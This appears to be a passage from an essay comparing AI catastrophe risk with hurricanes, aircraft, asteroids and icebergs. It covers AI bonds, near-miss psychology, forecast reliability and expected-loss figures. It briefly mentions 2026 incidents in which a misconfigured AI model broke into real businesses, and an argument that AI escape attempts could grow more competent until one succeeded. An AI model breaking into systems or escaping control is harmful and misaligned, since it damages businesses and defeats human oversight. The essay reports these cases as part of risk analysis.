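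One advantage of AI bonds over hurricane bonds is that they could make the disaster they cover less likely. Under the proposal, a developer with poor safety practices would pay more, which would give it a reason to improve. AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. That is possible, but investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

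### Lucky escapes

People who come through one storm unharmed may prepare less for the next. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested this in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). In the first experiment, volunteers decided whether to buy flood insurance for a house. Those who learned that the house had escaped damage in similar past storms by luck were less likely to buy the insurance. The result was the same for members of the public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

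In the second experiment, the volunteers decided whether to evacuate as a hurricane approached, and the researchers told them the probability of damage. Past luck still had a strong effect on their choices, even though everyone with the same forecast faced the same risk. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiments don't show how many people would stay at home in a real storm, but they do show that people can treat past luck as evidence of safety even when they are told the probability of damage.

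A 2012 follow-up paper by the same researchers found that the effect depends on how people see the escape. People took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The AI break-ins of 2026 could have either effect, depending on whether a company presents them as proof that the damage stayed small or as a case in which a configuration error was enough for a model to break into real businesses.

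It is harder to tell whether people are wrong to relax after a near miss with AI than after one with a hurricane. Meteorologists know roughly how often hurricanes turn aside, so a homeowner learns almost nothing about the next storm when one does. Nobody knows how often a reckless AI system would cause a disaster, so each harmless incident is some evidence that such systems are less dangerous than people feared. But people would be wrong to consider only how little damage an incident caused and ignore how the system behaved.

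### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with hurricanes makes AI risk look better understood than it is. Shendruk contrasts AI forecasts with the chance of rain tomorrow, which is based on physics and centuries of data. Hurricane forecasters have both, and they can also check their forecasts against the storms that occur each season.

Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why listeners miss the difference. Most probabilities people come across, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure, so they assume that an AI researcher's number does too. Valentine compares finding out otherwise to learning that a financial adviser who gave your savings a 0.05% chance of going bust had only been guessing. Comparing AI risk to hurricanes strengthens this false assumption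 unless the speaker adds that no such procedure exists for AI.

In other ways, the comparison makes AI risk look too small, first in severity. A hurricane gets its energy from warm seawater, and the temperatures of the sea and the air limit how strong it can become, even though the wind scale has no upper limit. Farmers' Almanac's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* mentions a peak of 190 mph for Hurricane Allen in 1980. The deadliest tropical cyclone on record, which hit what is now Bangladesh in 1970, killed at least 300,000 people, or less than 0.01% of the world's population at the time. LEAP's global catastrophe would be more than 2,700 times as deadly, and no known physical law would stop an AI disaster before it reached that size.

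Hurricane damage is also local. NOAA's *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* lists the strongest winds in all four Category 5 landfalls as between 5 and 10 nautical miles from the storm's centre. Other parts of these storms did harm much further away, but electricians and doctors from undamaged states could still drive in and help. A fault in a widely used AI model could appear in every country on the same day, which would leave fewer people free to help.

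Warning time is the third way. The National Hurricane Center publishes track forecasts five days ahead and usually issues a hurricane warning about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. Warnings can greatly reduce deaths when people are able to act on them. Cyclone Sidr, which hit Bangladesh in 2007, was comparable in strength to the 1970 cyclone, but by then the country had shelters and a network of volunteers to spread warnings. Sidr killed about 3,400 people, roughly a hundredth of the 1970 toll.

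An AI disaster might give no such warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous. Each escape attempt would be slightly more competent than the last, and so would seem familiar until one succeeded. This is plausible for a gradual loss of control but less convincing for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. In those cases, smaller incidents can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it on a large scale, although people could miss these warnings too.

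The largest difference is that people build AI. Floridians can only strengthen their houses, buy insurance and leave when a storm approaches. With AI, companies decide whether to train a more powerful model, and governments can stop them. Edta compares AI to a natural disaster to set aside the question of what an AI system wants, but the comparison can also lead people to overlook these choices and spend too much effort on surviving a disaster and too little on preventing it.

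Human control can also make the comparison too alarming. Developers can test, repair or withdraw a model, so the risk could turn out to be much lower than a forecast that left out these measures. Prevention differs too, because abolishing advanced AI would mean giving up its benefits, whereas hardly anyone would object to abolishing hurricanes.

### Aircraft, asteroids and icebergs

Comparing AI to an aircraft rather than a hurricane makes it clearer that people build AI and can refuse to release it. In a 2023 article in The New York Times, Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. Axios made a similar comparison with Boeing. In both versions, it is clear who is responsible, and the obvious response is to keep the plane on the ground.

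But a passenger can take the train instead of flying, while someone who never uses AI would still be exposed to a catastrophe it caused. Aviation also has a century of accident investigations and a working idea of what a safe plane is. A regulator would ground a plane that failed its tests, and rival planes would have to pass the same tests. AI mostly lacks the institutions that the comparison depends on.

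*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a 2023 essay by the physicist Max Tegmark reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, uses an asteroid to convey the scale of the danger. Suppose half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. Tegmark writes that half of AI researchers give AI the same odds. One 2022 survey found roughly this, but in a larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5%, so at least half the researchers gave 5% or less.

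People can also settle disagreements about asteroids more quickly than disagreements about AI. In February 2025, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was large enough to destroy a city, a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further telescope observations reduced the probability almost to zero within days. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. Nobody can measure now how carefully companies will behave in 2035, for example. An asteroid also offers no benefits, so the comparison leaves out the reason people are building AI.

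Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses the iceberg as an example of a danger that someone had warned about. A ship's captain who hears of ice ahead can slow down without being sure of a collision. Price argues that the more people a mistake would kill, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. The iceberg is closer than the hurricane to the choice that AI companies face, because the captain controls the ship's speed. But it makes the choice look too easy, because slowing down delays a ship by only a few hours, while an AI company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival overtake it.

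Price's other main example, the space shuttle *Challenger*, shows how far apart two estimates of a small risk can be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 launches. Unlike estimates of extinction risk, these could eventually be checked against a count of losses. The shuttles flew 135 missions and were lost on two of them, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

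Price also suggests the accident rate of commercial flight, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. It is hard to say what would count as a "flight" for AI, and the limit is much stricter if it covers the whole century than if it applies separately to each year or each new model. Even so, the comparison shows how much the stakes matter. A crash might kill 150 people, whereas extinction would kill 8.3 billion, about 55 million times as many. At odds of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is a tiny fraction of one death for a single flight, but 830 deaths for extinction.
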